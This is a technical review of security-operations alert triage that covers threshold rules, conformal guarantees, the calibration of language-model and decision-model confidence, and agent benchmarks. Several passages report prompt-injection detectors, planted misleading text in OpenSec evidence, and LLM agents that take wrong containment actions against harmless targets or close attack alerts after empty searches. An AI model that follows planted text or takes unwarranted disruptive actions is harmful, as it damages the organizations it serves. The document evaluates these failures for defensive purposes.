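A cut-off may look safe on past alerts only by luck. *Conformal* methods account for this by using the rank of a new score among old ones. Suppose a SOC has scores for 199 known attacks and sets its lower cut-off at the tenth lowest. A new attack of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions around those scores. Ten of those positions are below the cut-off, so the system closes at most 5% of such attacks on average.

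Kisielewicz and colleagues use two such cut-offs, one from attack scores and one from benign scores. The system closes a request that looks typical only of benign traffic and raises an alarm on one that looks typical only of attacks. It escalates requests that fit both groups or neither.

Risk-budgeted thresholds limit the false omission rate instead. Messoudi and Mansar use a procedure called Learn Then Test. The user fixes a list of candidate cut-offs in advance, then tests them in order on fresh labeled cases. For each cut-off, the procedure counts the attacks among the cases that cut-off would close, then calculates the probability of finding that few or fewer if the true false omission rate were at the limit. The cut-off passes if that probability is 10% or less. Testing stops at the first failure. The chance of approving any cut-off whose true rate exceeds the limit is then at most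 10%.

Strict limits need many labeled cases. Even when none of the closed cases are attacks, approving a 5% limit takes 45 cases and approving a 0.1% limit takes 2,302. A loose limit may be useless in a SOC, because if only 1% of alerts are attacks, closing every alert satisfies a 5% limit.

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a cut-off, using eight decision models and baselines on most of six datasets. When they set the cut-off equal to the risk limit, the risk on test data exceeded that limit in 42% of settings. When they chose the cut-off that looked best on the calibration data, the risk exceeded the limit in 51.7%, though usually by less. With Learn Then Test, it did so in only 7.8%, but the method yielded no valid cut-off in 129 of 282 settings, and the system then has to treat every case as suspicious. None of the datasets contained SOC alerts, and 44–67% of their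 cases were positive, far more than in a live queue.

These methods limit different quantities. In the table, a hypothetical system receives 10,000 alerts, 100 of which are attacks. It closes 9,000 alerts, including ten attacks, and escalates the rest.

| Method | Quantity it limits | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Li's risk limit | Wrong automatic decisions, as a share of all alerts | 0.1% |
| Conformal lower cut-off | Closed attacks, as a share of all attacks | 10% |
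| Learn Then Test | Attacks, as a share of closed alerts | 0.11% |
| Benign budget | Escalated harmless alerts, as a share of all harmless alerts | 9.2% |

The last row is a simpler rule that Kisielewicz and colleagues also test. It escalates the highest-scoring alerts until it has used up a fixed allowance of harmless ones. This limits the workload but does not guarantee anything about catching attacks.

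### What attackers do to the guarantees

All of these guarantees assume that future alerts resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. Conformal methods require *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Learn Then Test requires independent draws from the same population. An attacker breaks both assumptions by using a new technique, or by adjusting a known one until the system closes the alerts it triggers.

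Kisielewicz and colleagues measured the effect by withholding one family of web attacks at a time from training and threshold-setting. One family was path traversal, in which an attacker alters a file path to reach files outside the permitted folder. With a conformal limit of 5%, ModernBERT, a small language model trained as a detector, closed 1.2% of attacks from known families but 65% of path traversal attacks. A benign budget of 5% reduced the problem but did not solve it. Under that budget, ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of path traversal attacks when it had trained on that family, but between 50% and 81%, depending on the training run, when it had not.

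Jev's conformal rule closed at most 2.5% of any withheld attack family. Jev's undisclosed training data may have included these public attacks, which makes this result weaker evidence than it appears. The same rule closed 23% of recent login-bypass exploits, which often look like ordinary use.

The workload limit can fail too. An attacker can fill the analysts' queue by sending harmless but unusual requests that the system escalates. Even without an attacker, an overall limit can hide too many escalations at one website. Jev escalated 88% of the harmless requests to one website and none of those to 11 others.

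### When there are more alerts than hours

The rule p > R / M assumes that the SOC has enough analyst time for every worthwhile review. If it doesn't, analysts should start with the alerts that offer the most expected benefit per hour and stop when time runs out. When all reviews take equally long and all misses cost the same, this means working down from the highest probability. If time runs out at an alert with a 9% probability, the SOC is acting as if a miss costs about 11 times as much as a review. If its managers put the true figure at 50 times, the next review would have an expected benefit of about 4.5 times its cost, which is a good argument for hiring more analysts.

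*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines the aim as covering the most threats within the analysts' time, and adds that most studies still report classification scores. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) chooses how many groups of alerts to send, and notes that the best number grows as misses are weighted more heavily. Yet its main queue has a precision of 96%. A SOC that considered a miss as bad as 50 reviews would keep sending groups until the next one had only a 2% chance of being an attack, and by then precision would normally be much lower.

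A SOC also needs some spare analyst capacity. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models a SOC in which analysts normally spend 80% of a shift on alerts and can go up to 100% in an emergency. That gives them 25% more capacity, and a larger surge creates a backlog unless managers or on-call staff help.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) scores detection systems by the share of attacks they find within a limit of ten false positives a day. In a simulation of a large company's network, simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 a day, they found 1%. When the network grew tenfold and the limit stayed at ten, the tested systems found half as large a share of attacks.

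Canale also used a language model to filter alerts before they reached the analysts. It removed 90% of the false positives it received, along with 31–44% of the attacks. For every 100 false positives, the model saves analysts 90 reviews. If missing one attack is as bad as doing 50 extra reviews, the filter is worthwhile only when there are fewer than about four to six attacks per 100 false positives.

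Limiting when the model could close alerts helped. In Canale's final system, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts to analysts, and the model could close others only when its confidence was high. In three simulations, the model closed none of the 25 attacks that the policy left to it. But 25 is a small sample, and in three new simulations it closed four attacks.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

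Analysts also miss attacks. If an analyst recognizes a share d of the attacks they examine, a review prevents only d × M of the expected loss, and the threshold becomes R / (d × M). With d at 90%, a 2% threshold rises only to 2.2%. Analyst error hardly changes which alerts are worth reviewing, but it limits how much loss reviews can prevent.

A 2026 model appears to show that too much review is harmful. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, calculate that final detection falls from 0.971 when analysts review 12% of alerts to 0.885 when they review all of them. Over the same range, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.126 to 0.007. The detection formula is

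D = 0.984 × [r × 0.90 + (1 − r)]

where 0.984 is the share of attacks that trigger an alert, r is the share of alerts that analysts review and 0.90 is the analysts' detection rate. The term (1 − r) means that the system acts automatically on every unreviewed alert and always succeeds. Under that assumption any human error lowers detection, so zero review is best for detection even if analysts are 99% accurate.

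If unreviewed alerts wait in the queue, the result reverses. Detection is then 0.984 × r × 0.90, which rises from about 0.11 at 12% review to 0.885 at full review. More review improves detection whenever analysts catch a larger share of attacks than automatic action stops. The paper's 90% is an illustrative value, not a measurement. It is consistent with SIR-Bench's estimate for experienced analysts, but the assumed 5% false-positive rate is much lower than SIR-Bench's 20–30%. The model also holds accuracy constant however many alerts arrive, and selects alerts for review at random instead of by risk.

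Even on the paper's numbers, full review may be the better choice. In 10,000 events at the paper's 2% base rate, full review misses about 17 more attacks but avoids about 1,170 needless automatic actions. Leaving aside analysts' time, it is the better choice unless a missed attack does more harm than about 70 needless actions.

The reviewer can also be another model. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested prompt injection detectors that passed uncertain inputs to a language model for the final decision. The combined systems missed at most 1% of attacks only when they escalated more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewing model, and they still blocked 41–46% of harmless inputs. The reviewing model had been tuned to avoid misses, and it flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs in the tuning data.

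Their illustrative costs are 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, which puts the average cost at about 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking everything would have cost only 0.12 per input, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. With so many attacks, sending inputs for review makes little sense. A SOC's queue is mostly benign, so neither the escalation rate nor the costs apply there.

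### Finding the right target and hitting others too

The decision to act can go wrong even when the diagnosis is right. In Barnes's OpenSec test, a language model has 15 steps to investigate a simulated intrusion and contain it. The attacker keeps advancing in the meantime, and some of the evidence contains text planted to mislead the model. Barnes has published two sets of results for the same four models. The set that the project's leaderboard also uses puts the share of episodes with a wrong containment action at 45–82.5%, compared with 72–97% in the other, and gives these counts out of 40 episodes:

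| Model | Episodes with any action | Episodes with a wrong action | Wrong, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

Every model identified the real threat whenever it acted, but most also acted against harmless targets. Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with the most restraint. The last column suggests that this came mainly from acting less often, since in the episodes where Sonnet acted, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to take at least one wrong action. Only 38–54% of the models' containment actions came after they had checked trusted evidence about the target.

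Barnes's web article *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) adds four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which took a wrong action in 97.5% of episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 92.5%. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date. The settings may also have held the models back, because the tests did not request extended reasoning, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 used none, according to the project's leaderboard, OpenSec (2026).

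Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 episodes, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all of them. It had 15 fewer episodes with a wrong action than GPT-5.2, but 15 more with no action. If GPT-5.2's correct actions stopped the attacker, an organization that fears data theft more than needless shutdowns would have been better off with GPT-5.2.

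## Where a model's confidence comes from and when it fails

Threshold rules require a probability of attack, which a system can get in several ways. It can read the probability from a language model's internal scores, prompt the model to state it, repeat the question and count the answers, prompt another model for it, or use a decision model built to output probabilities. These methods measure different things, so they can give very different numbers for the same alert.

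### The probability of the answer word

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a program asks for a one-word answer to whether an alert is malicious, it can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at that point and calculate

p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Kisielewicz and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model. The division ignores the probability of every other word. If "yes" has 6%, "no" has 54% and everything else has 40%, the result is 10%, which doesn't show that the model might well have used neither word. For two very long web requests, neither word was among Qwen's 20 most likely tokens, so those requests got no score.

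The result measures how likely the model is to continue the text with "yes" rather than "no". That likelihood is usually related to whether the alert is malicious, but it also depends on how the question is worded. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability depends on that reasoning too. A model that has just argued that a tunnel is harmless will probably answer "no" with near certainty, even if it misread the log.

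In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked seventeen fast systems to choose the next action in a given situation from a list. They took the confidence of Gemma-4-31B, another open-weight language model, from the likelihood it assigned to each option. Its confidence averaged 98%, but it was right only 79% of the time.

### Confidence stated in words or numbers

A model can also write "85% confident" or "high confidence" beside its verdict. This works even with hosted models that do not reveal token probabilities. But the model generates this figure like the rest of its text, without checking how often it has been right about similar alerts. Lan and colleagues, whose reviewing model stated its probabilities this way, note that they are not equivalent to token probabilities. A model could write "85%" whether it had chosen the word "malicious" with a probability of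 99% or 55%.

Stated confidence can be too high or too low, depending on the model and the subject. It can also be too coarse. If a model gives only multiples of 5%, an analyst can't tell whether an alert is above or below a 0.5% threshold.

A model may also be much better at classifying alerts than at ranking their priority. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to classify 178 alerts and rank each as low, medium, high or critical priority. Several models caught most of the true positives, but the rankings were poor. Some models found most of the high-severity alerts only by also ranking many other alerts too high.

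### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If 14 of 20 answers are "malicious", the estimate is 70%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) contrasts this repeated sampling with a decision model, which returns 0.7 in a single pass.

The estimate from N answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For 14 out of 20, that is about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take 84 answers. Low probabilities are harder to estimate, because 20 answers can give 0% or 5% but nothing in between. If the model answers "malicious" 0.5% of the time, it takes 200 answers on average to get that answer once.

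Agreement among a model's answers measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If an assistant has no information about how common tunnels are on a university network, all 20 of its answers can be wrong for the same reason.

Kisielewicz and colleagues found that varying the question did not help identify attacks. They asked six decision models four differently worded yes-or-no questions about each web request. In five of the six, the answers disagreed less on unfamiliar attacks than on harmless requests. Escalating requests based on disagreement as well as the score caught fewer attacks than using the score alone, for the same number of harmless requests escalated.

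Agreement among different models is weaker evidence than it looks, because their errors are not independent. Li and colleagues found 141 situations in which all 14 reasonably accurate fast systems chose a wrong action. If each system's errors had fallen at random among similar situations, the expected number of such situations would have been zero.

Repeating a question can still help with borderline cases. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) repeated questions with the answer options in different orders and averaged the results, but only where the model's confidence was low. This improved accuracy on the task most sensitive to option order, without asking every question four times. The method can't catch wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, because it never repeats those questions.

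### A separate judge

A second model, called a judge, can read the alert and the verdict and estimate whether the verdict is right. Its estimate measures how plausible the verdict looks from the evidence it is given. A judge that sees only a draft report can detect a contradiction in the report but not a log entry that the report left out. A calibrator, such as the one CrowdStrike uses, is a model or formula built only to estimate whether a verdict is right.

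Checking the facts in a report may not be enough. Li and colleagues asked each system to answer factual questions about a situation and to choose the next action. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. A judge that approved any decision based on accurate facts would have approved most of these systems' wrong actions. However, the situations came mainly from text games, household simulations and customer service. In the simulations, 5–42% of a system's actions marked wrong were as good as the approved ones.

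A judge's confidence is useful only if it is lower when the judge is wrong. AUROC can measure this too, as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong judgment has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Laya, a small open-weight decision model, as a judge of other models' answers and found an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.53, which is about chance. The escalation rule limited the harm by accepting only 3–5% of Laya's judgments in the main test.

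Jev did better in the same research. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) quotes values of 0.75 to 0.87 on three benchmarks, but only 0.52 on prose without a reference answer, which a SOC's judge often lacks too.

### The direct output of a decision model

A decision model has a dedicated output layer that its developers train to give accurate probabilities. TypeSafe AI released a decision model called Jev as a hosted service in September 2026. Cloudflare followed in October with Clef, which adds such a layer to a Qwen language model and uses the Brier score in training.

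A model's confidence measures how often its answer would be right on cases like those in training, and a SOC's queue may be quite different. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), which covered 37 datasets with 346,009 requests, found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated on average when it chose among listed options. According to Kisielewicz and colleagues, the same study found that Jev's yes-or-no probabilities needed a tuned threshold. This affects triage because "is this an attack?" is a yes-or-no question. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), which tests decisions about images as well as text, reports an average calibration error of 4.5% for a newer version, Jev 1.14.

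A model's average calibration error hides large differences between tasks. Messoudi and Mansar measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 when Jev screened prompts for harmful content, 0.19 when it looked for prompt injection, and 0.29 when it judged whether scientific papers were relevant to a query. The form of the question also matters. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite a test by Rafe and Das in which swapping "yes" and "no" flipped about half of Jev's answers.

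### How far apart current models are

Late-2026 systems differ much more in calibration than in accuracy. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the ECE ranged from 2.6% for Cygnet, whose developers included a calibration step, to 26.6% for Vega-27B. Jev's was 6.8%. Vega-27B was underconfident, with an average confidence of only 51% even though it was right 78% of the time, while Gemma was overconfident. A SOC that escalated every verdict below 90% confidence would send analysts most of Vega-27B's correct verdicts but almost none of Gemma's mistakes.

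General-purpose language models also differ in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly, including those it declines.

The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not as a share of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and either decline or get wrong the other 300. The first has a rate of 60%, so it gives 180 wrong answers, about 20% of all the answers it gives. The second has a rate of 5%, so it gives 15 wrong answers, about 2% of its total. An answer from the second model would therefore deserve far more trust, although both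 models know the same amount. The test covers questions of fact, so a model's rate does not show how often it would guess about an alert.

### A preregistered test of Laya

Nandakishore tested whether the error rate promised for a confidence threshold would hold on new cases, and committed to a written analysis plan before fitting anything. The model was a version of Laya that its publisher, Convai Innovations, had trained for four kinds of office workflow, including security incidents. The test had 400 synthetic cases with five questions each. Another language model had supplied the reference answers, so "correct" here means only that Laya's answer matched that model's.

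As released, Laya was underconfident at every level of confidence. It answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 55.3%. The main cause was a badly chosen temperature, the number by which a program divides a model's log-odds before turning them into probabilities. The released temperature for yes-or-no questions, 1.98, turns 70% into 61%. Nandakishore fitted a single temperature on half of the cases and got 0.469, which turns 70% into 86%. With this temperature, the ECE on the other half fell from 0.204 to 0.037.

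However, the written plan was to use whichever of six correction methods best fitted the first half, which was isotonic regression. On the second half, its log score was 0.77, worse than the uncorrected model's 0.70. The next step was to find the lowest confidence threshold that kept errors among accepted answers to 10% or less. At that threshold, 70%, the error rate was 9.2% on the first half but 14.0% on the second. Accepted answers were still right 6.5 percentage points more often than a random selection, so the confidence was informative even though the error rate exceeded the target.

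Of the 177 security answers that passed the threshold in the second half, 26 were wrong. The most confident error was a severity grade of 3 where the reference was 4. The mistake was modest, but Laya's corrected confidence in it was 100%, and no threshold can catch an error at that level. Isotonic regression was partly responsible, because it raised the highest confidence values to exactly 100%.

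Nandakishore later traced the missed target to using the same 1,000 answers for both the correction and the threshold. With the single temperature instead, the error rate was 9.4% on the first half and 10.0% on the second, but Laya answered 60% of the questions, down from 67%. That comparison was not part of the original plan.

Little of this carried over to a new task in a small follow-up with 120 claims about 24 invented documents. Laya was right on 62% of the claims and accepted a third of the unsupported ones. Its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59, and no threshold met the 10% target.

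### Seven attack families, held out in turn

A SOC needs to know how a model's confidence changes when an attack is new. Kisielewicz and colleagues designed *Escalate or Close* to measure this for web attacks. Their harmless traffic came from recordings of people using 692 real websites. They created each attack by replacing the value of one parameter in a real request with an attack string from a public collection. In the original benchmark, every attack used the same request template, so a classifier could perfectly separate attacks from harmless traffic without reading the attack strings.

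The strings belong to seven families:

- cross-site scripting, which plants a script in a web page
- path traversal, which reaches files outside the permitted folder
- command execution, which makes the server run commands
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into input
- XML external entities, which abuse a program that reads XML files
- Log4Shell, which exploits a flaw in a logging library
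- Shellshock, which exploits a flaw in a command shell.

In each of seven rounds, the researchers kept one family out of training, recalibration and threshold-setting, and used it only for testing. They trained three detectors on the remaining families: ModernBERT, a fine-tuned version of Laya, and a simpler model that counts short character sequences. They did not train Jev, Clef or other decision models on the data.

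The researchers then recalibrated every model with *Platt scaling*. If s is the log-odds of a model's raw score, the corrected probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The numbers a and b are those that best fit the known outcomes when attacks and harmless requests have equal total weight. As before, a confident miss is an attack that scores below 0.05 on this equal-numbers scale.

The table shows averages for the three largest families (cross-site scripting, path traversal and command execution), using each model's own probabilities before recalibration.

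| Model | ECE, known families | ECE, held-out family | Confident misses, known | Confident misses, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clef | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ModernBERT | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.7% | 30.0% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 0.02 | 0.18 | 3.3% | 32.9% |
| Character-sequence model | 0.13 | 0.42 | 14.4% | 55.3% |

Of the five models, ModernBERT was the best calibrated on known attack families but among the worst on unseen attacks, so a buyer who tested only on known families would have missed this weakness. Platt scaling reduced the model's confident misses on unseen attacks from 30% to about 21%, and two other correction methods did no better.

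Path traversal was the hardest attack family for ModernBERT. Across ten training runs on the same data, the model gave 37% to 60% of held-out path traversal attacks a recalibrated probability below 0.05. The rate was 76% for attacks written in the plainest form, so obscure encodings do not explain the misses. The model confidently missed only 3% of cross-site scripting attacks, so the miss rate for one new family is a poor guide to the rate for another.

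The runs differed only in their random starting points and in small variations in the computation. All ten escalated at least 98.4% of known attacks, so a developer could not have picked the safer run from those results. Averaging the probabilities from all ten runs still left 38% of path traversal attacks with a probability below 0.05.

Jev and Clef stayed nearly calibrated on held-out attack families. After recalibration, their share of confident misses was less than half a percentage point higher on these families than on known ones. Calibration error, measured by squaring the gaps between predicted and observed rates before averaging, rose by 0.019 for Jev and 0.026 for Clef. Both models also ranked held-out attacks above harmless requests almost perfectly.

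Low confidence alone would not have produced this result. Laya without fine-tuning also made no confident misses on path traversal, but it ranked attacks poorly, so its probabilities did little to help an analyst choose which requests to open.

### How much the hosted models' results prove

The test's main weakness is that Jev and Clef may have trained on these attacks, since all seven families are public and neither company has fully documented its training data. The test therefore shows how the two models handle attacks missing from a customer's records, but not how they would handle an attack new to everyone.

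The researchers looked for cleaner evidence in exploits published after each model's release. When the models were allowed to escalate 5% of harmless requests, Jev escalated all nine exploits published after its release, and Clef escalated four of five. With only nine cases, Jev's true escalation rate for such exploits could be as low as 66%, and all nine belonged to known types of attack.

The researchers also tested 423 exploits for vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026, taken from a security scanner's templates. Jev escalated 98% of them and Clef 97%, but the models might have been reacting to the unusual paths and random strings in scanner requests instead of the attacks. To check, the researchers replaced the attack in 62 exploit requests with an ordinary value, such as a search term. Jev escalated 37% of these harmless versions and Clef 27%, far above the intended 5%.

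Jev still scored every exploit request above its harmless twin, so it was responding to the attack as well as the request's shape. The evidence that detectors trained on older exploits do the same is much weaker. ModernBERT, one such detector, escalated 99% of the recent exploits but also 89% of their harmless twins. A classifier that could not see parameter values caught 93% of the exploits, which suggests that a high catch rate on this test can come almost entirely from recognizing scanner traffic.

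A model's probabilities can also become unreliable when harmless traffic comes from a different source. Jev gave an attack probability above 0.5 to only 0.6% of the recorded browsing requests, but to 91.8% of the harmless requests in a synthetic dataset from 2007. Detectors trained on local data did better than Jev and Clef on that dataset. The dataset favors trained detectors because its harmless requests contain much that looks like an attack and its attack families share telltale patterns. Even so, Jev could also overestimate the probability of an attack in a SOC whose legitimate traffic looks strange.

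### Why recalibration does not cover new attacks

Recalibration converts scores to probabilities using past outcomes. Suppose that, on the equal-numbers scale, 2% of past requests with a certain score were attacks. Recalibration gives every later request with that score a 2% probability of being an attack. If a new kind of attack mostly gets that score, most of its attacks also receive 2%, however many arrive. More records of the older kinds of attack would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

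The new attacks may still rank above most harmless requests. In three of the ModernBERT runs, the cut-off for escalating the top 5% of harmless traffic was a probability of 0.023 to 0.031. A rule based on rank therefore escalated 9–14% of the path traversal attacks, even though the model had confidently classified them as harmless. An analyst who took "3%" literally on the equal-numbers scale might have closed them.

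Attacks change gradually as well as through new families. After allowing for attack type, the share of recent exploits that ModernBERT escalated fell by 8.3 percentage points for each later year of publication, and Qwen2.5-7B's share fell by 6.9 points. Both models predate every exploit with a known publication date. The trend covers only two years, and it can't separate changes in the attacks from differences in what the models might have seen.

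Text written by an attacker can also shift a model's verdict and its probability, because the model reads that text as part of the evidence.

The model itself may also change. Kisielewicz and colleagues sent Jev the same 500 requests every week from 6 October to 3 November 2026. On version 1.13.0, the probabilities moved by at most 0.01 on average. Version 1.14.0 moved them by 0.067 on average and pushed 19 requests across the 50% mark. By late October, customers who had not specified a version were getting the new one. Cloudflare gives no version number for Clef, so its customers could not pin a version.

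Some of these changes are easier to handle than others. If only the base rate changes, the conversion formula can correct the probabilities. After a model update, a SOC can rerun a fixed set of alerts and recalibrate. If its harmless traffic changes, it can collect new examples fairly quickly. If an attack is new, the SOC has nothing to recalibrate on until someone finds and labels some cases, which is less likely to happen if the system closes those alerts.

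A separate measure of how unfamiliar a request looks may help a little. When Kisielewicz and colleagues added one to their best ModernBERT run, the share of held-out path traversal attacks it escalated rose from 81% to 87%, with little change for the other attack families. They recommend that operators test a detector over several training runs, using attack families held out of everything they fit. A SOC with labeled incidents of several kinds can do this before it lets a model close alerts.

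## Missing evidence: finding nothing is not the same as finding it safe

A system can base its probability only on the evidence it has gathered. Many benign verdicts rest on a search that found nothing, and the value of that result depends on whether the search would have found something in a real attack.

Suppose an alert reports a Cloudflare tunnel on a payroll server, and three assistants each call it benign. The first found an innocent explanation: an administrator had requested the tunnel in a ticket and confirmed it. The second found no explanation, but it searched the server's complete process, login and network records for the surrounding days and saw no other sign of an intruder. The third ran the same search and also found nothing, but the server had stopped sending logs a week earlier. Its search could not have found anything, so the result is no reason to close the alert. Yet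 the second and third assistants could both truthfully write "no further suspicious activity".

### What an empty search is worth

Let π be the probability of attack before the search and s the share of attacks that the search would expose. If benign activity never produces the trace in question, Bayes' rule gives

P(attack | empty search) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

If 10% of 1,000 alerts are attacks, 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless. A search that detects 90% of attacks finds nothing for 10 attacks and all 900 harmless alerts, so an alert with no findings still has about a 1% chance of being an attack. A search that detects 30% finds nothing for 70 attacks and the same 900 harmless alerts, so the chance is about 7%. Searching a server that sends no logs leaves the chance at 10%.

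If missing an attack is as bad as doing 50 reviews, an alert can be closed when the probability of an attack is below 2%. For an alert that starts at 10%, a search that finds nothing brings the probability below 2% only if the search would find at least 82% of attacks. Uncertainty about the logs lowers that detection rate. If a search finds 90% of attacks when the logs are complete, but there is a 50% chance that the machine sends no logs, the search finds only 45% of attacks overall, and an empty result lowers the probability only to about 6%.

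A second search helps only if it could find attacks that the first one missed. If the probability of an attack is 10% and a search that would detect 70% of attacks finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3%. A second empty search with the same detection rate lowers it to about 1% if the two searches miss attacks independently, but doesn't lower it further if both depend on the same missing log.

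The software company 3CX repeated a search in this way in 2023, after the security product SentinelOne flagged its desktop app, into which attackers had inserted malicious code. *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (Vumetric, 2023), a copy of a story from The Register, quotes the chief executive's explanation. The company checked the app on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, got the all clear and treated the alert as a false positive. It checked again a few days later and got the same result. Antivirus products are best at recognizing malware that resembles known malware, so a clean scan was weak evidence that a newly altered app was safe, and the second scan added little. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action* (Dissent, 2023) relays an Ars Technica report that the company did nothing for a week.

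Sometimes finding nothing should raise the probability of attack. If administrators file tickets for 80% of legitimate tunnels and intruders never do, a missing ticket raises a 10% probability of attack to 36%. Under the same assumptions, finding a ticket would rule out an attack. Most innocent explanations are less conclusive because they may also fit an intruder's activity. An explanation that fits half of harmless alerts and a quarter of attacks lowers a 10% probability only to about 5%.

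### How agents treated empty searches in ALERT-BENCH

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, tested how language-model agents handle empty searches. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity from a test network through Wazuh's monitoring software. An agent receives one alert, decides what to search for in the surrounding records, then closes or escalates the alert. The sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) relate to an attack.

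The researchers tested five agent designs, all with the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools. Direct-Prompt runs up to three searches and then answers. ReAct chooses each search based on the last result. Self-Consistency takes a majority vote among three ReAct runs. Self-Refine criticizes and revises its own decision, and Chain-of-Verification writes questions to check itself before deciding.

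Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. Empty searches accounted for many of the misses. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records, and Direct-Prompt closed 80%.

Closing these alerts usually looked right, because most alerts were harmless. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Of these, 937 were benign and 211 (18%) were attacks. Attacks made up the same share of the whole sample, so finding no records gave the agents essentially no information about whether an alert was an attack. Among alerts that agents closed after finding some records, about 9% were attacks.

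More searching did not fix this. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when all its searches returned results, but only 11.9% after two searches returned nothing. Some attacks leave fewer traces, which may explain part of this difference. Still, at least one design escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so most of them were recognizable with the tools available.

Reviewing the same evidence again also did more harm than good. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and it made 74 of those 95 changes without retrieving a new record. The agents took no more care before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned results before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

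### How AIDA cut the misses, and at what cost

The same researchers built AIDA, a system with a stricter rule for closing alerts. It divides the work among four components:

- The *Strategist* decides what to search for and proposes a verdict, citing the evidence.
- The *Executor*, ordinary software with no language model, runs the searches and records whether each one returned records, came back empty or failed.
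- The *Adversary* challenges the proposal using the recorded evidence, without access to the Strategist's private reasoning.
- The *Judge* decides, or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a limit of three.

The Judge's instructions state that a lack of supporting threat events is not enough to close an alert. The evidence must explain the activity as benign, or the alert's own content must show no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or unusual behavior.

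AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always found some records before deciding on an attack alert. It also gave analysts more work, escalating 18.4% of alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs. However, attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so any system that caught them all would have had to escalate at least that share. Only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were harmless. But in a queue where one alert in 1,000 was an attack, the same error rates would produce about 12 false escalations for every attack caught.

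AIDA also cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 2 cents for the cheapest of the other designs. Much of that cost may be unnecessary. On a subset of 300 alerts with 54 attacks, the Strategist working without the Adversary and Judge caught 50 attacks, the same number as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Adding the other two roles reduced false escalations from five to one, but a difference that small could be chance. The reduction in misses therefore seems to come mainly from the Strategist's instructions and the way the Executor records evidence, though the test did not separate their effects.

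Those instructions tell the Strategist to try other search terms and time windows after an empty result, and they warn that in reconnaissance the alert itself is often the only signal. They suited the benchmark unusually well because 220 of its 225 attack alerts were for web reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a site for hidden pages or weak software. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts.

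The attacks were also easy to separate with hindsight. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed fewer attacks than AIDA and made fewer false escalations. Nobody could have chosen that filter without knowing the labels, but it shows how little variety the test contained.

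The sample was also an easy test of AIDA's second ground for closing an alert, that the alert's content looks ordinary. Its largest group was 433 successful mail logins, all harmless. In a real queue, a login by an intruder with a stolen password would also look ordinary, so the alert's content would give no reason to keep it open.

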